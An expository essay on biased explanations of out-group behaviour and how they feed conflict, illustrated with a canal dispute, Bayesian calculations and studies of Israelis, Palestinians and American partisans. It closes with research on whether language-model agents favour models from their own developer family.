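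Either kind of explanation can mention the actor or the circumstances. Suppose the upper village's gatekeeper deliberately shuts the gate:

| | Mentions the actor | Mentions the circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | He wanted to fill his tanks | The well had failed |
| Background | He is greedy | Upstream villages in this valley have always taken water first |

A researcher who sorts explanations into person and situation causes will group "he wanted to fill his tanks" with "he is greedy", although anyone with empty tanks might want to fill them. The wording can also mislead. "He shut the gate because the well had failed" and "he shut the gate because he thought the well had failed" give the same reason, but the first sounds like a circumstance and the second like something in his head. Knobe and Malle add in *Explanation of Behavior* that if "dispositional" means only stable traits, many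 ordinary explanations are neither dispositional nor situational.

Malle and colleagues found that actors and observers did differ in three choices that matter in this theory: whether to give reasons or background, whether to mention beliefs or desires, and whether to include a verb such as "thinks" or "wants". Mentioning beliefs draws attention to the actor's reasoning, while mentioning desires draws attention to what the actor lacks. In the canal dispute, the lower villagers might explain their own actions with reasons ("we needed the water") and the upper village's actions with background ("they're like that up there"). A score based on person and situation could miss this difference.

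Much of the evidence holds up despite the objection. Malle accepts that people explain unintentional behaviour much as they explain physical events, by naming causes, so the older categories remain usable for accidents, failed examinations and lost matches. Finchilescu's division of explanations into favourable and unfavourable doesn't depend on where the cause lies, and neither do Islam and Hewstone's scales for how lasting and how general a cause is. When Catholics and Protestants explained the other side's violence, most of their internal explanations were unflattering, which is more informative than knowing only that they were internal. The linguistic bias is also unaffected, since it concerns how lasting a description makes the behaviour sound.

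Results that rest only on a count of internal and external causes are harder to interpret. If participants answered the same question about both groups, a difference in the counts still shows that they treated the groups differently, but it doesn't show that they thought worse of anyone's character, because some of the internal causes may have been sensible reasons for the behavior.

### One rule, different starting points

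Treating two groups differently isn't always a mistake. A lower villager whose neighbours have cut off her water before has better grounds for suspicion than someone who has just moved to the valley. To see when the pattern is an error, we can compare her conclusions with those she would reach by Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

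New odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the claim is true ÷ how likely it is if the claim is false)

Let the claim be that a village is hostile, meaning that it is disposed to hurt the village at the other end of the canal. This avoids the choice between person and situation. Suppose that in a dry week, hostile villages and other villages behave as follows:

| What the village does | Hostile village | Other village | Ratio |
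|---|---|---|---|
| Harms the other village | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Does it a kindness | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each harm multiplies the odds of hostility by 3, each kindness halves them, and a quiet week leaves them alone. The lower villager starts with a probability of 0.4 that the upper village is hostile, and of 0.1 that her own is. Over the summer, each village does the other three harms and three kindnesses. The evidence is the same for both villages, so she multiplies both odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3.375:

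Upper village: 0.4/0.6 × 3.375 = 2.25, which is a probability of 0.69

Own village: 0.1/0.9 × 3.375 = 0.375, which is a probability of 0.27

She now thinks that her neighbours are probably hostile and that her own village probably isn't, although the two have behaved identically. She applied the same rule correctly to both, so the difference comes entirely from her starting probabilities, which statisticians call priors.

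Even a single act can produce Pettigrew's pattern in this way. After one harm, the probability of hostility is 0.67 for the upper village and 0.25 for her own. After one kindness, the probability that a village is *not* hostile is 0.75 for the upper village and 0.95 for her own. If we treat these as the rates at which she would explain each act by the village's character, her interaction contrast is (0.67 − 0.25) − (0.75 − 0.95), or about 0.6, which is as large as the biased villager's in the earlier worked example. People don't actually explain acts at these rates, but a positive contrast alone doesn't prove faulty reasoning.

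Her conclusions go wrong if she leaves out some of the evidence:

| What she counts | Probability that the village is hostile |
|---|---|
| Upper village, all six acts | 0.69 |
| Upper village, harms only | 0.95 |
| Own village, all six acts | 0.27 |
| Own village, kindnesses only | 0.01 |

She becomes almost certain that her neighbours are hostile because she ignores their kindnesses, and almost certain that her own side isn't because she ignores the harms it does. Each of Pettigrew's four ways of explaining away a kindness changes the kindness's ratio from 1/2 to 1, so it no longer counts as evidence about the group.

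Treating an act as uninformative is sometimes right. As Kelley's discounting principle implies, the ratio is 1 for a kindness that the district official ordered. If he had ordered one of the three kindnesses, the correct probability would have been 0.82 rather than 0.69. The mistake is to treat an act as uninformative without evidence that it was, or to demand much less evidence for doing so when the other side has been kind. Beal and colleagues' participants come closest to showing this mistake, because they were given an explanation that reflected well on the out-group and it did not change their impressions. Even they might have had some reason to doubt such explanations.

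The other possible mistake is in the prior. If the villager had no good reason to start at 0.4 for the upper village and should have started at 0.1, as she did for her own, the six acts justify only 0.27. Years of living beside the canal may justify a higher prior for the upper village, but a neighbour's abstract description or a stereotype she has never checked may not.

An unfounded prior can also grow through double counting. Suppose the flow drops one night for an unknown reason, and that such drops are as common below friendly villages as below hostile ones. The drop is then no evidence either way, so her probability that the upper village is hostile should stay at 0.4. But if she decides that the upper village must have caused the drop because she already suspects them, and then counts the night as a harm, her probability will rise to 0.67. After a second such night it will be 0.86,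 though she has learned nothing about her neighbours. Hostile attribution is especially dangerous here because it makes an ambiguous event look like evidence for the suspicion that led to the attribution.

More evidence reduces the effect of different priors, though slowly. After ten harms and ten kindnesses by each village, the probabilities would be 0.97 and 0.86. They are closer than before, but only because she now suspects both villages. A harm counts for more than a kindness in this example, so a village needs about eight kindnesses to make up for five harms.

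Most experiments can't show whether a participant's prior was sound, because researchers seldom ask what participants believed beforehand or why. Taylor and Jaggi's Hindu clerks read about identical acts by Hindus and Muslims, but they may have had very different expectations of the two groups. Minimal groups make the comparison fairer, but people tend to favour their own group even there, as Tajfel's participants did, and someone who knows this has a modest reason to expect worse treatment from the other group.

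### When kindness might be a trick

A lower villager could defend her refusal to count the upper village's kindnesses by saying that hostile people sometimes pretend to be kind, so opening the gate proves nothing.

The example already allows for some pretence, since a hostile village does a kindness in 2 weeks out of 10. Her defence fully succeeds only if hostile villages are kind as often as other villages, which would raise the ratio from 1/2 to 1. If they were kind more often than others, a kindness would be a reason for alarm. This is plausible when the kindness takes little sacrifice and the pretence would bring an advantage, for example if the upper village opens its gate for an hour on the day the official visits, just before he decides who controls the canal. It is much less plausible when the upper village gives up water that its own crops need and nobody else is watching.

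She also has to accept what this belief implies about other weeks. The three probabilities for a hostile village must add up to 1. If it does a kindness in 4 weeks out of 10 instead of 2, it must do something else less often:

- It may do less harm. If harm falls from 3 weeks in 10 to 1, hostile villages do harm no more often than others, and the three harms stop being evidence of hostility. Her probability stays at 0.4.
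- It may have fewer quiet weeks. If these fall from 5 in 10 to 3, every quiet week becomes evidence that the upper village is not hostile, with a ratio of 0.6.

In the second case, the summer also included six quiet weeks. Counting everything, she should put the probability at 0.46. This is lower than both the 0.69 she would have reached by taking the kindnesses at face value and the 0.95 she reached by ignoring them. A suspicious villager can treat kindness as a trick without contradicting herself, but she can't treat harm, kindness and quiet weeks all as signs of hostility.

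The same reasoning applies to her own village. If hostile villages often feign kindness, then her village's three kindnesses to the people upstream are no evidence of goodwill either, and the upper villagers have as much reason as she does to suspect a trick.

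## How biased explanations feed conflict between groups

Once the two villages suspect each other of tricks, a misjudgement on one side can change how the other behaves. Suppose the lower villagers decide that the upper villagers cut off their water out of hatred. They may break the gate in revenge. If the upper villagers later offer to share the water, the lower villagers may take the offer for a trick and send no one to discuss it. The broken gate and the refused offer then give the upper villagers some reason to believe that the lower villagers hate them.

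Psychologists have proposed links like these to explain why some conflicts continue when both sides could gain from a compromise. They have usually tested each link separately, on different people, and some links have much better support than others.

| Link | In the canal dispute | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People attribute the other side's harm to hatred or bad character | They cut the water because they hate us | Surveys of groups in conflict |
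| This makes them favour retaliation | We should break their gate | Experiments that changed a related belief, but not the explanation itself |
| It makes them discount concessions | Their offer must be a ploy | Experiments on who made an offer, and a case study of one statesman |
| It makes them refuse to negotiate | There is no point in talking to such people | Correlations, and experiments on whether groups can change |

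### Love for us, hatred for them

Catholics and Protestants who watched films of violence in Northern Ireland gave mostly unflattering internal explanations for the other side's attack. But an internal explanation of violence can also be flattering, such as that someone fights out of love for his own people. *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) found that people tend to attribute their own side's aggression mainly to love of its members and the other side's mainly to hatred, which it called the motive attribution asymmetry.

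The asymmetry differs from Pettigrew's claim in two ways. First, love and hatred are both internal causes, so counting only internal and external explanations would not distinguish them. Second, participants explain a single kind of behaviour, involvement in conflict, whereas Pettigrew compared kind acts with harmful ones.

Waytz and colleagues first asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans what motivated a party when it clashed with the other, using scales from 1 to 7. Participants who rated their own party put its love for its members at 4.47 on average and its hate for the other party at 3.63. Those who rated the opposing party put its hate at 4.56 and its love at 3.53. The ratings covered milder feelings than these labels suggest, since "love" combined empathy, compassion and kindness, and "hate" combined dislike, indifference and hatred.

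They then surveyed 497 Israelis by telephone and 1,266 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza in person. Everyone was asked why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza, and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. Participants rated each motive from 1 (certainly not the reason) to 4 (certainly the reason). The averages were:

| Motive | Israelis' rating | Palestinians' rating |
|---|---|---|
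| Israelis' love of Israel | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Israelis' hatred of Palestinians | 2.30 | 3.45 |
| Palestinians' love of Palestine | 2.23 | 3.34 |
| Palestinians' hatred of Israelis | 3.27 | 3.29 |

Israelis and Palestinians both rated their own side as motivated more by love than hatred and the other side as motivated more by hatred than love, although Palestinians rated their own side's two motives almost equally. When Waytz and colleagues made participants choose one motive for each side, 90% of Israelis said Palestinians were motivated by hatred, and 83% of Palestinians said the same of Israelis. For their own side, 72% of Israelis and 58% of Palestinians chose love.

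Israelis and Palestinians gave nearly the same rating to Palestinian hatred of Israelis, but Israelis rated Palestinian love of Palestine more than a point lower than Palestinians did. So Israelis seem to have overlooked a motive that Palestinians claimed, but not to have exaggerated Palestinian hatred. Palestinians, however, rated Israeli hatred more than a point higher than Israelis did.

Waytz and colleagues suggest that people seldom notice an enemy's love because enemies show it mostly among family and friends, while they show anger in front of opponents. This explanation fits the Israelis' ratings better than the Palestinians'. However, a population may also describe its own motives inaccurately. Waytz and colleagues think that expressing hatred may be more acceptable in a group with less power, and if so, Israelis may have understated their own hatred.

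Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found the asymmetry again among Democrats and Republicans, and asked whether it was stronger in people who felt threatened. Their two samples had 635 and 641 participants, and 500 people from the later sample answered again after three months. Participants answered 24 questions about whether the other party threatened their own party's power, resources or values. They also rated one party's motives. Hughes and Stewart subtracted the hatred rating from the love rating, so a higher score means a kinder view of that party's motives.

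Participants who felt more threatened viewed the other party more negatively. For each additional standard deviation of perceived threat, the other party's score was 1.17 points lower in one sample and 0.92 points lower in the other. Their own party's score differed by less than 0.05 points in either sample, so threat was associated with disparaging the other party rather than favouring one's own.

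Studies of explanations outside violent conflict have mostly found that people flatter their own group more than they disparage the other. Hughes and Stewart think the American parties may be different because their members combine strong hostility with disagreements about right and wrong. They measured threat but didn't manipulate it, so they can't say whether it causes people to take a darker view of the other party's motives. Threat in the first survey did predict how participants saw those motives three months later, but the analysis didn't control for how they had seen them at the start. The effect could also run the other way, since someone who believes that another party acts from hatred has good reason to feel threatened by it.

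People can also think badly of their opponents without believing they act out of hatred. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* reports that Democrats and Republicans each considered the other side more unintelligent than immoral. Waytz and colleagues asked only about love and hatred, so their participants could not say that the other party had misunderstood the issue. If the lower villagers think the people upstream are fools, they still blame a lasting trait, but they have less reason to want revenge.

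### Expecting more hostility than there is

People also overestimate how much the other side dislikes what their own side does. Lees and Cikara (2019), in *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, studied this with short scenarios, such as one in which a party tried to make a governor from the other party disclose their taxes. Some participants read that their own party was doing this and estimated how much a member of the other party would dislike it. Others read that the other party was doing it to theirs and said how much they disliked it. The estimates were much too high, both among 408 online participants and in a sample of 536 people that matched the American population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and income.

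Party loyalty can't fully explain the error, which was about as large when the scenario mentioned only "Party A" and "Party B". Participants also overestimated how much other members of their own party would object to the other side's actions, though by only a third to a half as much. Part of the error therefore seems to come from a belief that people in any political group react badly.

The error disappeared when the party's action helped the other party, such as sharing control of a board that redraws electoral districts. Participants then predicted the other party's reaction accurately. In scenarios about men and women, women overestimated how much men would object to a change, while men predicted women's objections fairly accurately, and women did object more than men.

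Lees and Cikara then tested whether the error affects what people think of the other side's motives. They gave 1,122 participants the political scenarios and told some of them how members of the other party had actually reacted. This information weakened those participants' belief that the other party was deliberately obstructing the process by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. The reduction was about 5 points larger for each additional 20 points of error in a participant's estimate.

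Because Lees and Cikara randomly assigned participants to receive the correction, this is good evidence that overestimating hostility is one cause of the belief that opponents act in bad faith. The effect was small, though, and they found no sign of it a week later. By then they had lost about a quarter of the participants, and they asked a more general question, so they could have missed a weak lasting effect.

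Ruggeri and colleagues repeated two of these experiments with 10,207 participants in 26 countries, using divisions between groups that mattered locally. *The general fault in our fault lines* (2021) reports that both the overestimate and the benefit of correcting it generalised broadly. No other evidence on the chain covers as many places. However, the experiments concerned resentment of a policy, which is much milder than the hostility between groups that are killing each other.

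### From hatred to retaliation

The most direct test of this link would be to change how people explain an attack and then measure how much they want to retaliate. The closest experiments instead change what people believe about the other side's attitude to violence. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes two studies of Jews and Arabs. The great majority on both sides opposed violence, but each side thought the other was less opposed to it. When the researchers showed Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel how strongly the other group opposed violence, participants became more opposed to it.

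The participants may have come to think better of the other group's character, or they may only have felt less need to defend themselves. A lower villager who learns that nobody upstream is planning an attack can put down her stick and still think the people upstream are greedy. The experiment is therefore evidence of a link between expecting violence and supporting it, but it doesn't show that explaining the other group's behavior by its character matters.

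In 2016, Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau studied a more extreme belief, that an out-group sees one's own group as less than human. According to Lees and Cikara, they found that people who believe this are more likely to dehumanise the out-group in return, which leads them to support war and torture more. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, insulted students also saw more hostility in low marks from an out-group member and gave that person a smaller reward. Both reactions followed the same low marks, so the experiment can't show that perceived hostility caused the smaller reward.

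*Reciprocal escalation of violent extremism*, which combined experiments with surveys over time in Denmark, found some evidence that hostility between Muslims and non-Muslims is reciprocal. But the most common answer to every question about violent intentions was the lowest possible. Retaliation may therefore appeal to only a few people on each side, though those few can still do enough harm to shape what everyone else thinks of their group.

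Leaders sometimes make the link between hatred and retaliation explicit. Lees and Cikara give the example of George W. Bush, who told Congress in September 2001 that Al-Qaeda's members "hate our freedoms" and promised in the same speech to use every resource to defeat them. The speech shows how a leader can use an explanation to justify force. It does not show that the explanation caused the war, because the attacks that month would probably have led to a military response however Bush had explained them.

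### Concessions from the other side

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it. Researchers can test for it by showing everyone the same proposal and changing only the named author. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) did this with Israeli Jews in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, using a real peace plan that Israelis had written. Participants rated the plan less favourably when they thought it came from the Palestinians than when they thought it came from their own government.

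In another study by Maoz and colleagues, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed the other side had written it. The researchers also attributed a proposal to Israel's government, which was then dovish, meaning it favoured compromise. Arabs and Jewish hawks thought the proposal was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. The hawks were suspicious of a plan from their own government, so nationality alone doesn't determine whose offers people distrust.

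Distrusting an adversary's offer can be reasonable. Whoever drafts an agreement usually knows more than the other side about what its terms will mean in practice, so when the terms are vague, the author's identity is useful evidence. If the upper village offers "a fair share" of the water, a lower villager may reasonably suspect that this means whatever is left over, though she might take the same words from her own council to mean half. In a third study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether people devalue a proposal because they interpret its terms differently depending on who wrote them. The clearest sign of bias would be a lower rating for an adversary's terms when everyone already understood their effects.

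Reactive devaluation may also happen before people explain why the offer was made. A lower villager who thinks the offer is bad for her village doesn't see it as kind, so she has no kindness to explain away. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people discount concessions from adversaries, but weaker evidence that biased explanations are the reason.

How people judge an offer can depend on who delivers it and how the adversary responds, as well as on who wrote it. *The impact of third-party communications on the Israeli-Palestinian negotiations* (1999) describes an experiment in which Israeli Jews responded better to an appeal from an American than to the same appeal from a Palestinian, though the size of the advantage differed between hawks and doves. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* reports that Israeli Jews' opinion of their own side's concession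 depended on whether the opponents were reported to have accepted or rejected it. In the canal dispute, an offer might be better received if the district official presented it.

In *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), Ole Holsti analysed the public statements about the Soviet Union of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. When Dulles thought that Soviet policy had become less hostile, he tended to attribute the change to Soviet weakness or failure, and his general opinion of the Soviet Union did not improve. This explanation resembles the manipulable situation in Pettigrew's grid, and it gave him a reason to keep up the pressure after each concession.

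Holsti's study follows a real decision-maker over several years, but it is a single case. Dulles may have chosen his public words to reassure allies or Congress. He may also have been right about why the Soviet Union made some of its concessions, because a government under economic strain has good reason to cut military spending.

### Refusing to talk

To test whether the motive attribution asymmetry affects negotiation, Waytz and colleagues asked another 498 Israelis why a typical Palestinian supported firing rockets into Israel, and whether they were willing to negotiate about matters such as borders and the status of Jerusalem. Participants who saw more hatred relative to love in Palestinians' motives were less willing to negotiate, with a correlation of −0.23. They were also less likely to say they would vote for a peace deal (−0.15) and more likely to think that Palestinians can't change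 their basic nature (0.27). The asymmetry and willingness to negotiate shared only about 5% of their variation (the square of their correlation).

The link came mostly from perceived hatred. In a separate analysis by Waytz and colleagues, Israelis who saw more hatred in Palestinians were less willing to negotiate (r = −0.32), and those who saw more love were also slightly less willing (r = −0.11). Perhaps an enemy who fights out of devotion also seems unlikely to give way. If so, persuading each side that the other loves its own people may do little good unless it also reduces the hatred they perceive.

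Some of these Israelis first had to imagine a typical Palestinian's point of view, or how a typical Palestinian cares for family and feels pain when a loved one dies. Neither exercise changed how much love or hatred they saw. Taking another person's perspective had led Italians to describe a Maghrebi character less abstractly, but that character was invented and the task did not involve rocket attacks.

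Waytz and colleagues also tried to reduce the asymmetry by paying for accuracy. They asked 331 Democrats and Republicans about the other party's motives and offered some of them, chosen at random, a chance to win $12 for the most accurate answers. On the seven-point scales, the results were:

| | Hatred in the other party | Love in the other party | Optimism about reaching agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
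| No bonus | 5.27 | 3.89 | 3.14 |
| Chance of a bonus | 4.35 | 4.70 | 3.52 |

The bonus reversed the asymmetry. It also made participants more optimistic and slightly less convinced that the other party's nature was fixed. They were somewhat more willing to negotiate, but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.30). In this sample, the asymmetry was almost unrelated to willingness to negotiate (a correlation of −0.05). The direct evidence that the asymmetry makes people refuse to negotiate is therefore a modest correlation among Israelis that did not reappear among Americans.

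The bonus may also have changed participants' answers more than their beliefs. The instructions promised it to whoever best matched what members of the opposing party had said about their own motives, so a participant who thought those members were fooling themselves would still have done best to give the same answers. The increase in optimism suggests some participants did change their minds, but only a little.

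People who explain another group's behaviour by its character often also believe that the group will never change, and there is better experimental evidence about this belief. *Promoting the middle east peace process by changing beliefs about group malleability* (Halperin, Russell and colleagues, 2011) began with a survey of 500 Israeli Jews. Those who thought that groups can change had more positive attitudes towards Palestinians, and those with more positive attitudes were more willing to compromise.

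Halperin and colleagues then ran three experiments that led participants to believe either that groups can change or that their nature is fixed. According to Stanford Center on Longevity's *Belief that others can change could be a powerful tool* (2011), evidence that groups can change made Israeli Jews, and Palestinians in Israel and the West Bank, more willing to compromise on key political issues. Because the researchers randomly assigned which evidence each participant saw, the belief itself must have caused the difference.

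The samples were small, with 76 Israeli Jews in one experiment and 59 Palestinian citizens of Israel in another. But *Testing the impact and durability of a group malleability intervention* (Goldenberg, Cohen-Chen and colleagues, 2018) replicated the findings outside the laboratory with 508 Israelis in three locations. Stanford News' *Jewish, Palestinian-Israeli teens cooperate better after learning people can change* also describes some evidence about behaviour, from an experiment in which a lesson about groups in general improved cooperation among teenagers without mentioning a particular adversary.

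These experiments show that people are more willing to compromise when they believe that groups can change. Participants weren't asked to explain an attack, so the experiments don't show that attributing harm to a group's character makes people believe the group can't change. The only evidence for that link is a correlation of 0.43 between seeing more hatred in Palestinians and believing that Palestinians can't change, among the Israelis studied by Waytz and colleagues.

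### Does the quarrel itself explain both?

The two villages do need the same water. A serious conflict of interest might make people think the worst of each other's motives and unwilling to negotiate, without either causing the other. In that case, correcting their explanations of each other's behavior would not reduce the fighting.

The correlation of −0.23 among Israelis could easily have arisen in this way. Suppose that some Israelis believe the land can't be shared, and that this belief has a correlation of 0.48 with seeing hatred in Palestinians and −0.48 with willingness to negotiate. If nothing else connects seeing hatred with willingness to negotiate, their correlation will be 0.48 × −0.48, or −0.23. The published figure is a simple correlation that doesn't control for participants' political outlook, so it can't rule this out. The same objection applies to Hughes and Stewart's results,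 because a real clash over power or values could make people both feel threatened and become suspicious.

A conflict of interest may make such beliefs more common, but it can't explain why ratings changed in the randomised experiments, where only the information differed. Maoz and colleagues changed the name on a peace plan, while the plan itself and the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians stayed the same. The participants in Lees and Cikara's experiment had the same political interests whether or not they received the correction.

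However, the experiments don't show how much of a conflict is due to beliefs and how much to interests. Halperin and colleagues made people more willing to compromise, as measured by a questionnaire. Persuading two governments to sign a treaty is much harder, and the treaty would still have to settle borders and the status of Jerusalem.

### When distrust is accurate

Another objection is that people may distrust their adversaries because the adversaries are hostile. In the Bayesian example, a villager with good reasons for her initial suspicion could correctly conclude that the upper village was probably hostile. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency to answer in a certain way, not necessarily an error. Their Israeli participants rated Palestinian hatred almost the same as Palestinians rated it themselves.

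In experiments, people do sometimes choose to act from hatred. In *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm tested this with football fans and supporters of political parties, using games where players could keep their money, help their own group or hurt the other group. They conclude that hatred can play an important part, depending on how hostile the groups are, whether the conflict is moral, and whether players actively harm the other group or merely deny it a benefit. Hughes and Stewart add that players in these games were more likely to act against the other group when this only meant withholding money.

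People can be right that another group dislikes them but overestimate how much. *Why partisans feel hated* asked Democrats and Republicans to rate their feelings towards each other's party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The averages were between about 18 and 22, so the dislike was real, but most participants thought the other party disliked them more than it did. Such comparisons depend on people reporting their feelings honestly, and Lees and Cikara acknowledge that some of their participants may have played down how much they minded.

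Even if a downstream villager is right that the people upstream hate her village, she may be wrong to believe they always will. Halperin and colleagues' experiments concern this belief about the future, which matters more than the belief about the present for deciding whether talks are worth trying.

People who expect hostility may also provoke it, which can make their distrust more accurate. In an invented example, two villages each have 10 points of hostility because of a water shortage, plus half of the hostility they see in the other village. If both see each other accurately, each village's hostility settles at 20, because 10 + 20/2 = 20. If each always sees 10 points more hostility than there is, it settles at 30, because each sees 40 and 10 + 40/2 = 30.

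In this example, both objections are partly right. The shortage alone accounts for 20 of the 30 points, and a villager who estimates her neighbours' hostility at 40 is mostly correct. But the other 10 points exist only because each village overestimates the other's hostility, so correcting the error on both sides would remove them even if the water supply did not increase.

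## Whether AI agents treat other developers' models as an out-group

Language-model agents are language models that take actions, often over many steps and with tools or other agents. Companies increasingly run agents from several developers in one system, where the agents plan, write code and review one another's work. If each agent gave less weight to messages from other developers' models regardless of content, the system would make less use of good advice, and the agents might split into rival groups by developer.

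A model has an out-group if it systematically treats one group differently based on group membership rather than anything the members have done. It doesn't need to feel loyalty or dislike. Researchers can test for this as Taylor and Jaggi did with Hindu clerks, by keeping the behaviour the same and changing only the actor's group. An agent that accepts an answer from a Qwen model but rejects the same answer from a GPT model is treating GPT models as an out-group, even if it would explain both models' conduct in the same way.

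### Boundaries and cues

Several boundaries could matter to an agent, and researchers have tested some of them more directly than others.

| Boundary | Example | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or model family | Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT models | They show agents one another's family names |
| Lineage | A Qwen model and another company's model trained on its outputs | Experiments with family names do not separate it from family |
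| AI or human | An AI agent and a person in the same discussion | They tell the agent which participants are human |
| Arbitrary group | Team Blue and Team Gold | They give agents meaningless labels, as in minimal groups |

A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name. A lineage is a set of models related by descent, through a shared base model, successive versions or training on one another's outputs. The two are usually the same, but if a company retrains a Qwen model and sells it under a new name, the new model has Qwen's lineage but belongs to a different family.

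An agent can respond differently to other developers' models only if it can tell them apart from its own developer's models. It may see a label, such as "Qwen" beside another agent's name, recognise a style of writing, or remember how particular agents behaved earlier.

### Factions that follow the label

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested family labels in two games with 9, 12 or 25 agents drawn from three to five families of open-weight models. In Leader Election, every agent votes for a leader each round and sends a message to two others. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least three-quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, agents vote to remove one another, and each removal takes about two-thirds of the votes. The group succeeds if it shrinks to a target size before time runs out.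 In both games, all the agents win or lose together, and the rules give no reward for favouring one's own family.

The researchers gave some groups no family labels and others true ones, and for the rest they shuffled the labels, so that a Qwen model might be told it was a Gemma model among Nemotrons. They ran each set-up 50 times.

To look for factions, Del Giudice and colleagues recorded how often an agent's next vote matched the vote that another agent had just sent it. An algorithm then grouped agents that tended to agree into clusters. The researchers scored how well these clusters matched the families, from about 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match. The scores were 0.02 to 0.08 without labels, but with true labels they rose to 0.24 to 0.53 in Leader Election and 0.55 to 0.76 in Exclusion.

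When the labels were false, the factions followed the false labels, with scores of 0.18 to 0.35 in Leader Election and 0.55 to 0.69 in Exclusion. The match with the agents' true families was mostly close to zero, and was noticeably higher only in some groups of nine, where shuffling a few labels among a few agents inevitably left some overlap.

Labels also made the groups less successful. Del Giudice and colleagues added a third task, in which agents elected a leader whose answer to a difficult science question became the group's answer.

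| Task | Agents | Success with no labels | With true labels | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 96% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 88.7% | 95% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 82.5% | 50% | 57.5% |
| Science questions | 9 | 81.8% | 75% | 72% |
| Science questions | 12 | 72.2% | 64.1% | 61.9% |

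Across the five rows for the two games, true labels reduced average success from 96% to 81%. The loss ranged from 4 percentage points in the easiest setting to more than 30 in the hardest. Exclusion with 25 agents succeeded in only 8 of 100 attempts without labels and never succeeded with them.

Del Giudice and colleagues found that groups of agents without labels did not divide by model family, although the agents had a stylistic signal available. Messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable to that model, even under false labels. The models were also poor at recognising themselves. With no label, they named their own family in 35% of answers, and when given a false family name, they repeated it in 78%.

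The experiment can't show whether lineage matters separately from the family name, because each family contributed a single model, so agents that shared a name also shared a lineage. Since style alone did not divide the groups, two related models with different names probably wouldn't favour each other without knowing they were related. They might if someone told them.

### Favouritism or a convenient way to coordinate

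Perhaps the labels just gave the agents a way to coordinate. Nine agents who must agree on a leader and have no reason to prefer any candidate may use anything that narrows the choice. An agent could suggest "Let's all back a Qwen agent" for that purpose without preferring its own model family.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that agents use group labels to coordinate. When Del Giudice and colleagues replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral, factions still formed. In Exclusion games with three equal families of three agents, the factions matched shuffled colours even better than shuffled family names (0.95 against 0.69). A low opinion of teal models can't explain this result. However, people also favour their own side in minimal groups, which are based on arbitrary labels, so the colour results fit favouritism as well as coordination.

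The agents' messages also suggest that they sometimes used labels as names for voting blocs. In one Leader Election game, an agent that had been told it was a Gemma model urged others to join "a unified GPT front", even though its own label placed it outside that bloc. One message is weak evidence, but words such as "team" and "count" were also more common in Exclusion when the labels were shuffled than when they were true.

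The groups' lower success doesn't refute the coordination reading, because a rule that helps each family agree can stop the whole group from agreeing. Suppose there are three families of three agents. Electing a leader takes seven votes, and two families together have only six. In Exclusion, removing the first agent takes six votes, so two families can combine to remove the third family. They must then remove three more agents to win, but each removal from a group of six takes four votes, and each family has only three. The game stalls unless an agent votes against its own family. Most labelled groups of nine still won, so their agents can't all have voted strictly by family.

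The science questions are harder for the coordination reading to explain, because a right answer gives agents a better basis for agreement than a label does. Factions formed on these questions too, and labelled groups answered correctly less often. However, several agents may hold the same answer and still need a way to choose a leader among themselves.

Leader Election was also not quite as neutral as its rules suggest, because the instructions told agents that the leader would be the group's only direct channel to humans and would pass on their orders. That might lead an agent to want a representative of its own kind. A cleaner test would give everyone an obvious alternative, such as backing the agent with the lowest number when the vote is split. If factions disappeared, the agents had probably been using labels because they had no better way to choose. For now, the games show that agents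 treat one another differently according to label, but not that they prefer their own family.

### Whose majority counts

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, used a task that required no coordination. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with one right answer and showed each model the answers of seven other participants, who had all chosen the same wrong one. The model then answered alone. They measured conformity, or how often a model abandoned its own answer for the majority's. Without group labels, the conformity rate was 13.3%.

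| Groups | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% (not significant) | 6.9% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% (not significant) |
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

Models were thus about half as likely to follow a GPT majority as an unlabelled one. The evidence that they followed their own family more is weaker. Ten of the 12 models did so, and the increase was the same size as for Group Blue, but it varied more between models and could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

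Soffer and colleagues trace the uncertain result to Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that followed the unlabelled majority 40.8% of the time and conformed less under every label. Without that model, the increase for a model's own family grows to 4.4 points and is clearly significant. Dropping an outlier after seeing the results makes a significant finding easier to get, so a new sample of models would be better evidence.

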